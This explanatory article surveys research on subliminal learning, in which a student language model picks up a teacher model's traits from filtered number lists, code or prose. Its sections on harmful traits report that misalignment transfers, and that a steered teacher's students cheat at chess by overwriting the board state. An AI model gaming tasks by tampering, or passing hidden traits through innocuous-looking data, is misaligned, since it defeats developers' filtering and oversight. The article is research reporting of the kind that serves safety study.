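# Subliminal learning: how language models pass on traits through unrelated data

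## The original experiments and their repetition

Subliminal learning occurs when one language model passes a behavioural trait to another through training data that has no visible connection with the trait. In the standard example, researchers tell a model to love owls and have it write lists containing only numbers. They then train a second model on those lists. When they ask the second model for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" far more often than it did before the training. Alex Cloud, Minh Le, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

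The experiments use distillation, which is training one model to imitate the outputs of another, often to make a smaller or cheaper model. The model that produces the training data is the teacher, and the model trained on that data is the student. Each starts as a copy of a base model, an existing model with particular weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on a smaller dataset. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, which shapes the model's answers while it is there but doesn't change the weights.

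### From owl prompt to owl answers

The original code is public. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran it with few changes, and their settings illustrate the procedure well.

Researchers usually give the teacher model a preference through a system prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and ends by telling the model to put that love into its answers. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned the preference into some teachers' weights. Those teachers pass on their preferences too, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

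The teacher then receives a short run of numbers and a request for up to ten more. Van der Weijden and colleagues sampled 30,000 such continuations per teacher, discarded everything except properly formatted lists of numbers, and kept 10,000. The filter is crude, but it excludes any mention of owls because the lists that pass contain no letters.

Next, the researchers train a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the 10,000 lists three times over, without the owl prompt. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how many of the 5,000 answers contain the teacher's animal.

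The design includes a control student, which trains in the same way on lists that the base model wrote with no owl prompt. The control is needed because training on number lists can shift a model's favourites whoever wrote the lists, so a raw count is not enough. The teacher's trait can explain only the gap between the student and the control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports such a shift with colours. Before training, the model put nearly nine tenths of its probability on "blue", out of 30 candidate colours. Zhao and Zhong then trained 30 students, each on lists from a teacher with a different favourite colour, and the probability of "blue" fell early in training in 29 of them.

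Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The owl teacher's dataset contained no words. Students trained on it picked owls 48 percentage points more often than baseline, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

### Code, reasoning and harmful traits

Developers have little reason to distil a model on random numbers. Cloud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that wrote code or chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) for mathematics problems. Students picked up the teachers' preferences from both kinds of data, though Gisler and colleagues note that the strength of the effect varied from animal to animal. Blank and colleagues have since transferred traits through code with open models.

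Subliminal learning can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a fondness for owls. One such trait is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers and users intend. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teachers until they were broadly misaligned and had them continue number lists. The team also removed numbers with negative associations, because a malicious teacher might favour them. The students still became misaligned, as Gisler and colleagues recount. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that code and chains of thought from a misaligned teacher had the same effect.

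Askin and colleagues also produced the effect in open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers to a narrow kind of request, such as medical advice, and trained students on the teachers' responses to harmless prompts. Another model scored the students' answers, and an answer counted only if it was both misaligned and coherent. Misalignment transferred to the students, but the training data were ordinary prose, which can contain harmful hints far more easily than digits can. The experiment is therefore good evidence that misalignment passes from teacher to student, and weaker evidence that it can do so through data with no relevant meaning.

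Misalignment transfers less strongly than the owl figure might suggest. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) describe the effects in earlier work as modest and diffuse, with students becoming generally misaligned but not adopting any specific aim.

A later experiment, by three of the original authors and a colleague, did transfer a specific behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) pushed a teacher into cheating at chess by adding a vector to its internal activations. The model played against a chess engine that it could beat only by tampering, for instance by overwriting the state of the board. Three students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training and at most 7.3% for control students. The cheating teacher's students had a richer signal than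 the owl students because they trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and not only the numbers it produced.

### When teacher and student have different base models

The 2025 paper found that the owl preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model of the Qwen family, as Dubiński and colleagues restate. This result shaped most of the later work. If the lists contained a subtle hint about owls that any capable model could detect, a Qwen student should have detected it too. The failure suggests that the signal affects only a model whose weights are closely related to the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues supported that interpretation with a theorem about shared starting weights and an experiment on small digit-recognition networks.

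Dubiński and colleagues ran a version of the same check with a skill instead of a preference. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, excluding any that involved counting letters or spelling. A Qwen student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, showed no benefit from the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% with no training. Nemotron can learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

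Traits can sometimes pass between different models, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia-160M, a very small language model available in versions with different starting weights, a different order of training data, or both. They counted a student as a success only if it was more likely to name the target animal than every control student. With number lists as data, 97% of students succeeded when teacher and student came from the same model. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% succeeded, still many more than would by chance.

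The gains differed in size even more than the success rates did. Among the students that passed, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both respects. A few students in the second group gained far more, one of them 61 points. But Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In OLMo, a second family of small models, the gap was narrower, at 9.6 points against 2.5.

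They also tried another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text itself and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in this setup. The 2025 finding therefore holds up best as a claim that transfer is stronger between same-model pairs when the student learns from the teacher's sampled outputs. It is false as a strict rule that different models cannot pass traits to each other, and several groups have reported transfer across model families through ordinary prose.

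### The 2026 reproduction

Nobody can now rerun the main 2025 experiments exactly, because the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service is no longer available. Van der Weijden and colleagues used models with downloadable weights for their September 2026 reproduction. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, which were also in the original work, and added Mistral's Ministral 8B.

The overall pattern was the same with Qwen and the ten original animals, though the effects for eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the 2025 paper. The results became much less consistent when the team then changed the traits, the data and the model.

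The researchers chose actors and politicians as new traits. They asked the models to name their favourites, then picked names from the top, middle and bottom of the resulting distribution, aiming for geographical variety. The most dramatic result was for Donald Trump. Qwen's control student named him in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%.

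Van der Weijden and colleagues compare such results using log-odds ratios. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers, and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the student's odds divided by the control's. For Trump the ratio is about 8.6, which means the student's odds were more than five thousand times the control's. On this scale, politicians transferred significantly more strongly than animals. Actors also transferred somewhat more strongly than animals, but the difference was not significant. However, a high ratio is easier to reach for names that the control hardly ever produces. An animal that the control already names in a third of its answers would have to become almost the only answer to reach a ratio like Trump's, so part of the gap between politicians and animals may come from how often the control already named them.

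With Qwen, the effect reversed for some animals. Students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

The training also changed how often Qwen gave valid answers. The team used a Llama model to sort answers into valid ones, refusals and others. On the animal questions, about 99% of answers were valid for both the original Qwen model and the control student. For students of animal-loving teachers, the figure fell to about 50%, and the remaining responses were neither valid answers nor clear refusals. Some of them expressed the trait but broke the one-word format. The main measure counts any response that contains the target's name, so a student's naming rate can reflect both a changed favourite and a failure to answer the question as asked. The politician questions showed the opposite change. The original model and the control student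 refused to name a favourite politician 20 to 25% of the time, and students of politician-loving teachers refused less often.

The team used chess moves instead of numbers as data. They gave the teacher the opening moves of a game from a public database, and the teacher continued the game. Preferences still transferred, but less strongly than through numbers, and the drop was much larger for Qwen than for Gemma. Noise may partly explain the weaker transfer, because the filter checked only the notation, not whether the moves were legal, and the models seldom produced a fully legal continuation.

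They also varied the length of the numbers, restricting the teacher to two digits or one instead of the original three-digit maximum. One-digit lists produced the strongest transfer, with panda the only animal to break the pattern. The team had expected shorter numbers to weaken transfer by leaving less room for a signal. They suggest that a small set of symbols concentrates the signal, while three-digit numbers spread it out. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The signal is also hard to detect in the lists. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50.

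Ministral showed almost no effect for any kind of trait, with either numbers or chess. Van der Weijden and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that the vulnerability may be avoidable. That may be premature, because the study trained all three models with identical settings, and settings can affect whether a trait transfers. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for peacocks did not transfer to Qwen after two passes through the data but did after ten.

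Other groups have also found that transfer is inconsistent. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen, and preferences for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. Transfer was much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen. Morgulis and Hewitt tested the system-prompt version on four models and got meaningful transfer of animal preferences in only one, again Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the evidence from open models therefore comes from a single model that seems unusually susceptible.

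### When a related trait gains more

Nearly all of these experiments ask whether the student took up the teacher's own trait. In October 2026 Zhao and Zhong asked what happened to the other possible answers. They used 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, five open models, and several kinds of data, among them numbers, chemical symbols, solutions to mathematics problems and Python code. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they measured the gain

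$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)},$$

which is the average, over ten questions $q$, of how much training raised the log-probability of that answer. A gain of 1 means that the probability rose about 2.7-fold.

The teacher's own trait gained more than any of the other 29 candidates in 222 of 900 cases. If the gains had nothing to do with the teacher's trait, that would happen only about 30 times, so the results don't refute the original finding. In the other 678 cases, some other trait gained more. In one of them, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald".

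In 508 of the 900 cases, at least one of the traits that overtook the teacher's own belonged to the same group as the teacher's trait, such as the same family of hues or the same region of the world. This is weak evidence of a link between similar traits, because with groups of about five, random gains would produce an even higher count. Zhao and Zhong found better evidence by comparing averages. After they corrected for teachers and answers with generally high gains, distinct traits in the same group transferred to each other more than traits in different groups did, in all 30 combinations of model, data and trait type.

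A larger gain does not always mean a more frequent answer, since an answer that starts near zero can multiply many times over and still be rare. The vermilion teacher's student had its largest gain for red, but its most probable answer among the 30 colours was scarlet, at 83%, followed by red at 17%. Vermilion was at about 0.001%, so a researcher who counted only "vermilion" would conclude that nothing had transferred. A similar shift could explain the results for elephants, dogs and tigers in the reproduction, whose students may have moved towards other animals. That is a guess, because the published rates for those students cover only the teacher's own animal.

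### What the answers leave open

There is also some doubt about what transfers when a student does name the teacher's animal. The owl teacher loves owls and always has owls in its instructions, so a student that answers "owl" could have acquired the preference or only the topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* by making teachers that hated the animal. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60% of the time.

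With cats, the students seem to have picked up mostly the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. With other traits the attitude did matter. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and in 3% when their teacher hated it. For owls the figures were 9% and 0%. Even so, Amjith and colleagues found that students of the hating teachers gave "owl" or "crimson" a higher probability than the original model did, though not high enough for the word to come up often in their answers. The standard test would miss all of this because it uses only loving teachers and counts only the favourites that students name.

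Failures are also hard to interpret. When a Ministral student does not name the target, the teacher may have left no trace of its preference in the numbers, or the student may not have responded to a trace that was there. Tang and colleagues could distinguish these cases in Pythia by pairing teachers and students from different stages of the model's original training. Number lists from one intermediate stage had a stronger effect on later versions of the model than on the model at that same stage. So a weak effect when teacher and student are the same model does not establish that the model's outputs are harmless to others. Naming rates also do not explain how a list of numbers can affect a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues looked for that explanation in the weights that teacher and student share.

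## The mathematical argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues' explanation begins with a theorem about the case where teacher and student each take a single training step. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Each gradient step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the theorem, teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step towards a trait. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. According to the theorem, the student's step cannot move it away from the trait, to first order (ignoring effects that become negligible as the steps shrink).

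### The derivation

The proof is short if the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's change in weights, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then move by about $J\Delta_T$. The student is still at the starting point, so this difference is exactly its error. Gradient descent corrects the error by changing each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the outputs, which means multiplying by $J$ transposed. With step size $\alpha$, the student's change is

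$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T .$$

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the theorem in this form. The inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length can't be negative. The teacher's change was a step down the gradient of the trait loss, so a student that moves even partly in the same direction also lowers its own trait loss.

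The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs mean. Number lists work as well as sentences about owls, as long as the teacher's new weights change its outputs on them. If they don't, $J\Delta_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing. Language models usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability a model gives to the next token. This puts an extra matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the inner product still can't be negative, at least on average over the text the teacher might produce.

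### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its trait score is $w_1 + 2w_2$, and its one unrelated output is $w_1$. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and takes a gradient step to (0.1, 0.2), which raises its trait score to 0.5 and its unrelated output to 0.1.

A student that also starts at (0, 0) has an error of 0.1 in the unrelated output. With a step size of 0.5, it moves to (0.05, 0), and its trait score rises by 0.05. If it matched the teacher's unrelated output exactly, it would reach (0.1, 0), and its trait score would still be only a fifth of the teacher's, because $w_2$ does not affect that output.

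If the student instead starts at (0.5, 0), its output is 0.4 too high. Training moves it to (0.3, 0), which brings its output closer to the teacher's but lowers its trait score by 0.2. From (−0.5, 0), the same training would have raised its trait score by 0.3. Without a shared start, whether the trait score rises or falls depends on where the student begins. The theorem doesn't cover transfer between different models, so it is compatible with the transfer that Tang and colleagues found.

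The assumption about the teacher's step matters too. A teacher at (−0.1, 0.3) would also have a trait score of 0.5, but a student starting at (0, 0) would copy the drop in $w_1$, and its trait score would fall by 0.05. The teacher couldn't reach that point in one gradient step on the trait, though it could in a long training run that also had other objectives.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. This training also changes the extra outputs, because all the outputs are computed from the same hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

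The student starts from the teacher's original weights. It trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, with no digits or labels. When the researchers then test its digit outputs on real digits, it gets more than 50% right, compared with about 10% by chance, as Blank and colleagues recount.

The result varies a lot with the random start. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* and got a mean accuracy of 55.3%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

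Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, showed that the learning takes place in the hidden layer. They used a smaller network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs. The student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the weights of the extra outputs, accuracy stayed at the untrained level of 8.4%. When they froze the output weights and trained only the hidden layer, accuracy reached 73.1%.

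### How the skill gets through

Li and colleagues also worked out how a step on noise changes the digit outputs. In their simplest case the teacher takes one step on a digit image and the student takes one step on a noise image. The student's digit scores for that same digit image then change by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top}\,(-\nabla_z \ell), \qquad M = W_z\, K\, W_h^{\top}.$$

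Here $-\nabla_z \ell$ is the change in scores that would lower the teacher's loss fastest, which raises the correct digit's score and lowers the others. $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights of the digit outputs and the extra outputs, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the two step sizes. $K$ is a kernel, a matrix that measures how much changing the weights to alter the hidden layer's response to the noise image also alters its response to the digit.

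$M^{\top}$ describes how learning the digit shifts the teacher's extra outputs, and $M$ describes how copying those outputs shifts the student's digit scores. One matrix is the transpose of the other when the teacher and student share starting weights, so their product can't reverse the direction of the correction. If the starting weights differ, the two matrices are unrelated and the correction can point in any direction.

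The number of extra outputs matters because $M$ has one column for each, so a single noise image with three extra outputs can convey at most three independent directions of change. Li and colleagues found that student accuracy rose steeply as they added extra outputs and levelled off at between five and ten. The best students reached about 83%, compared with 96% for the teacher.

But that limit applies to each noise image separately, and different images convey different directions. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) got students to about 83% with a single extra output by using many more noise images. With only 1,000 images per pass, adding outputs stopped helping once students reached about 29%. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token it can produce, so the number of outputs is unlikely to limit it.

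Li and colleagues argue that noise works well because it excites the hidden layer in many different ways, while structured images excite it in only a few. If the kernel $K$ is close to zero, nothing transfers. In their tests, random noise transferred the most, real digits less, and digits with shuffled pixels or a constant image even less. For the real digits, lack of variety seems a likelier reason than a near-zero kernel, since one digit should overlap with another more than noise does.

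Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, using a teacher with a preference for cats. Students named cats in 91% of answers after training on number lists, 63% after training on replies to random English words, and 34% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with 3% for the control. This fits the prediction, but the medical answers all came from a pool of 30 questions, and that repetition might have weakened transfer regardless of the subject.

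### Whether the starting weights must match

Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict requirement. Their comparison can't establish that, because the student that didn't share the teacher's starting weights differed from it in both the hidden layer and the output weights.

Brockers and colleagues changed these parts one at a time. When they gave the student new random hidden layers and kept the output weights, transfer became less efficient but recovered with enough extra outputs. Transfer worked even when the student had an additional layer or was a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches. New weights for the extra outputs severely reduced transfer, and new weights for the digit outputs kept accuracy at chance.

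The MNIST effect can also arise in a way that the theorem doesn't describe. A student whose hidden layers start from different weights than the teacher's can learn an internal representation that reproduces the teacher's extra outputs. If that representation is close enough to the teacher's, the digit weights that the two models share can convert it into digit predictions.

Shared starting weights aren't always enough either. Brockers and colleagues widened the layer that feeds the outputs, while the teacher and student still had all the same starting weights. The teacher remained accurate, but at very large widths the student's accuracy collapsed, mainly because noisy gradients pushed the student's extra-output weights away from the teacher's.

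Zhang and Chen found that transfer can also fail when the teacher's outputs contain too little information about what it has learned. They trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network's weights and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a narrow network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher, with a wide margin of error. In small convolutional networks, it hardly ever did. In a simulated quantum circuit, the paper's main interest, the figure was about 95%.

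Zhang and Chen also estimated how much of the relevant weight change could be recovered from the digit outputs alone. The share was about 0.73 for the quantum circuit, 0.11 for the narrow network and close to zero for the convolutional ones. Transfer followed the same order. Similarly, the student in the two-weight example can't recover $w_2$.

### Training for many steps

The theorem doesn't guarantee the student's direction after the first step, because the student has then left the shared starting point. At every step of the MNIST experiment, Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would directly improve digit recognition. They used the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

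The cosine was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. Gradients aren't random directions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the alignment is real, though weak.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment causes the learning by removing it. They subtracted the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two agreed. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The intervention leaves in place the steps that happen to hurt digit recognition, so it isn't neutral, and the student's loss on digits did rise. Even so, it is the best evidence that such a small alignment matters when it accumulates. Liminal training, a proposed defence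 that only weakens the alignment early on, left most of the skill intact.

Li and colleagues suggest that the accumulation happens because the $MM^{\top}$ term keeps its sign over many steps, while two other terms, which come from changes in the Jacobian and from the teacher's training on other images, act as noise that averages out. They assume this averaging without proving it, but their measurements over 1,500 steps support it. The push towards the right digits was noisy but consistently positive when the starting weights matched, and there was almost none when they didn't.

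*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves a theorem about a whole training run. The theorem splits each update into a part that carries the trait signal and a remainder that counts as noise. If the total signal exceeds the size of the total noise, the trait grows. This is nearly true by definition. Researchers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but not to determine whether the condition will hold for a given model and dataset.

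The teacher's distance from the starting weights also matters. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate in the noise experiment, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal, but beyond some point the Jacobian at the starting weights no longer describes how the outputs change with the weights.

### The distance to language models

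The theorem predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In the original owl experiment, the student became 48 percentage points more likely to say "owl", but an increase of a millionth of a point would also satisfy the theorem. The guarantee is also the same for owls and raccoons, yet Blank and colleagues could not transfer a preference for raccoons in Qwen. A trait that changes the teacher's number lists more should transfer better, but calculating the difference between traits would require a measurement like Zhang and Chen's on a much larger model.

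The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model students usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. That rescaling can turn a positive inner product negative. Kitkana and Arora's students still learned digits with Adam, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports similar transfer in Qwen with plain gradient descent and with a variant of Adam. A bigger problem for the theory is that Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in three language models when they updated all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did see it in Pythia-160M.

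The owl experiment also differs from the theorem in how the teacher is created. The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but an owl prompt doesn't change them. The argument applies only if the prompt affects the number lists in much the same way as a small change in the weights would, which depends on what happens inside the model.

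## What happens inside language models during transfer

An owl prompt changes which numbers the teacher writes, and training on those numbers changes the student's weights so that it favours owls. To explain how this happens, researchers have looked for which numbers cause this and measured what changes inside the student.

### Which numbers carry the signal

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an early explanation, token entanglement. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens from an internal state of only a few thousand numbers, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens. Todd Nief and colleagues give the example of "087" in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The owl teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same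 would become more likely to say "owl".

Blank and colleagues recount that when Schrodi and colleagues later trained students without the entangled tokens, the preference still transferred. Schrodi's team attributed the transfer instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next numbers. Everywhere else, the owl teacher and the cat teacher would write the same number, so the student can't learn from those positions which animal its teacher prefers. When the team excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss, the preference no longer transferred.

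Whether the numbers matter by themselves or only in their context is less clear, and seems to depend on the model. Cloud's and Schrodi's teams both shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's lists, which preserves how often each number occurs but destroys the order. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, and 40 to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo-1B.

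Neither account explains how learning to write certain numbers becomes a preference. Blank and colleagues report that the student never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which suggests that training does more than make the word "cat" more likely.

### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt affects the teacher roughly as a steering vector does, where a steering vector is a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. The student then learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. The researchers measure both vectors in the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to.

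For the teacher's vector, they run the base model on number prompts with the trait prompt and again with a neutral prompt, and average the difference:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a number prompt, $s$ is the system prompt, and $h$ is the residual stream, usually at the marker that opens the model's answer. For the student's vector, they compare the trained student with the base model, both with the neutral prompt:

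$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, while for control students it stayed near 0.1. The team then subtracted the average across traits to remove any similarity that came from what all trait prompts have in common. Each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly unrelated to the other teachers' vectors.

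The team tested whether the vectors cause the transfer by adding and removing them. They removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists, with the cat prompt still in place, and that teacher's students acquired almost no preference for cats. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the preference transferred. Adding the student's vector to the untrained base model made it name cats much more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that vector to the base model's values removed over half of the trait behaviour.

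The rest of the behaviour remains unexplained, and in Qwen the added vector didn't fully reproduce the student's preference either. The team also chose different layers and strengths for different tests. In Qwen, for example, they took the student's vector from layer 10 and the teacher's from layer 20 or 23. The experiments are good evidence that a single direction can account for much of the effect, but they don't rule out that the student learns other things too.

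The account does explain how meaningless data can change a model's preferences. A cat vector raises the probability of "cat" in answers about animals, and it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. Filtering out the words leaves the shifted numbers in place. A student can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it more likely to answer "cat" when asked about animals. When Blank and colleagues added the cat vector at the start of Qwen's answer, the average loss per token on the teacher's lists fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from the cat prompt itself.

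Students learn random vectors in the same way. Those vectors have no recognisable effect on a student's output, so testing the student's preferences would not detect them.

This may explain why some animals fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues steered the base model with the teacher vectors for 16 animals and recorded how often it named each one. The correlation between this steerability and the strength of transfer was 0.752. Steering never made the model name any of the four animals that had failed to transfer, such as raccoons. Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation in Pythia, but it was no longer detectable once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. Their teachers were fine-tuned rather than prompted, so this doesn't refute the result in Qwen, but it leaves open whether steerability itself affects transfer or merely reflects how strongly the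 teacher prefers its animal.

The account also predicts that transfer between different models should usually fail. Models represent the same concept along different directions, so OLMo's cat vector affects its numbers differently than Qwen's does. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting the lists of Qwen teachers with the same traits. Training results also matched the prediction. When a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B taught students that started from the same model, the share of their answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. For students of four other Qwen2.5 sizes, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. The account could explain the weak transfer between different Pythia models if their vectors affect numbers in partly similar ways, but nobody has shown that they do.

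The effect of a prompt may not always reduce to a direction that people can interpret. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, froze a student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the number lists. The words closest to the learned vector were mostly about animals when the teacher was itself steered, but were uninterpretable when the teacher had a prompt. A vector learned from a prompted teacher could still affect behaviour through later layers, but its meaning can't be read from the vector alone.

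### Why students need so many lists

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines why experiments need thousands of lists if the student has to learn only one vector. The experiments used teachers with a known steering vector, $\Delta_T$, and the student trained only a vector of its own. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a few hundred lists were enough to recover $\Delta_T$ almost perfectly. When it learned only from the numbers the teacher had sampled, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information, but sampling adds noise that makes it hard to recover.

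The mathematics extends the theorem about shared starting weights. The student's first step points towards $F\Delta_T$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}\Lambda J\big].$$

$J$ now measures how the vector's entries affect the outputs, and $\Lambda$ is the extra matrix that cross-entropy introduces. $F$ stretches the directions that strongly affect the numbers and shrinks the others, so the first step can point far from $\Delta_T$ even with unlimited data. Further steps correct this. For a direction that $F$ scales by $\lambda$, the fraction of the teacher's vector that the student has recovered after $k$ steps of size $\eta$ is

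$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k .$$

After 50 steps, the student recovers 99.5% with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ but about 5% with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. The student therefore needs long training to recover the directions that barely affect the numbers, but the sampling error in those directions also grows with training. The equations imply that this error eventually reaches a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N\lambda}$ for $N$ training tokens. Training on more independently sampled lists reduces the error, but repeating the same lists does not.

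The derivation assumes that $F$ stays constant during training. That seems a reasonable approximation here, since the predicted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the one Chen and colleagues observed in Qwen. But their student could change only a vector, and ordinary students can fit the same numbers in many more ways.

### Whether LoRA produces the effect

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction:

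$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction $BA$ can have, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights without this limit.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their Qwen2.5-7B experiments, transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained students of a teacher with a preference for wolves using Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, then asked the students for their favourite animal under different system prompts. The untrained model's answer was "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

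| Prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT's | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The rate hardly varies with rank when the prompt is different. The small differences from 8.9% may reflect how the prompt affects the choice of animal, since the baseline is a single figure. But changing the prompt has inconsistent effects. Students that saw the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers, while the same change eliminated the transfer of a preference for cats.

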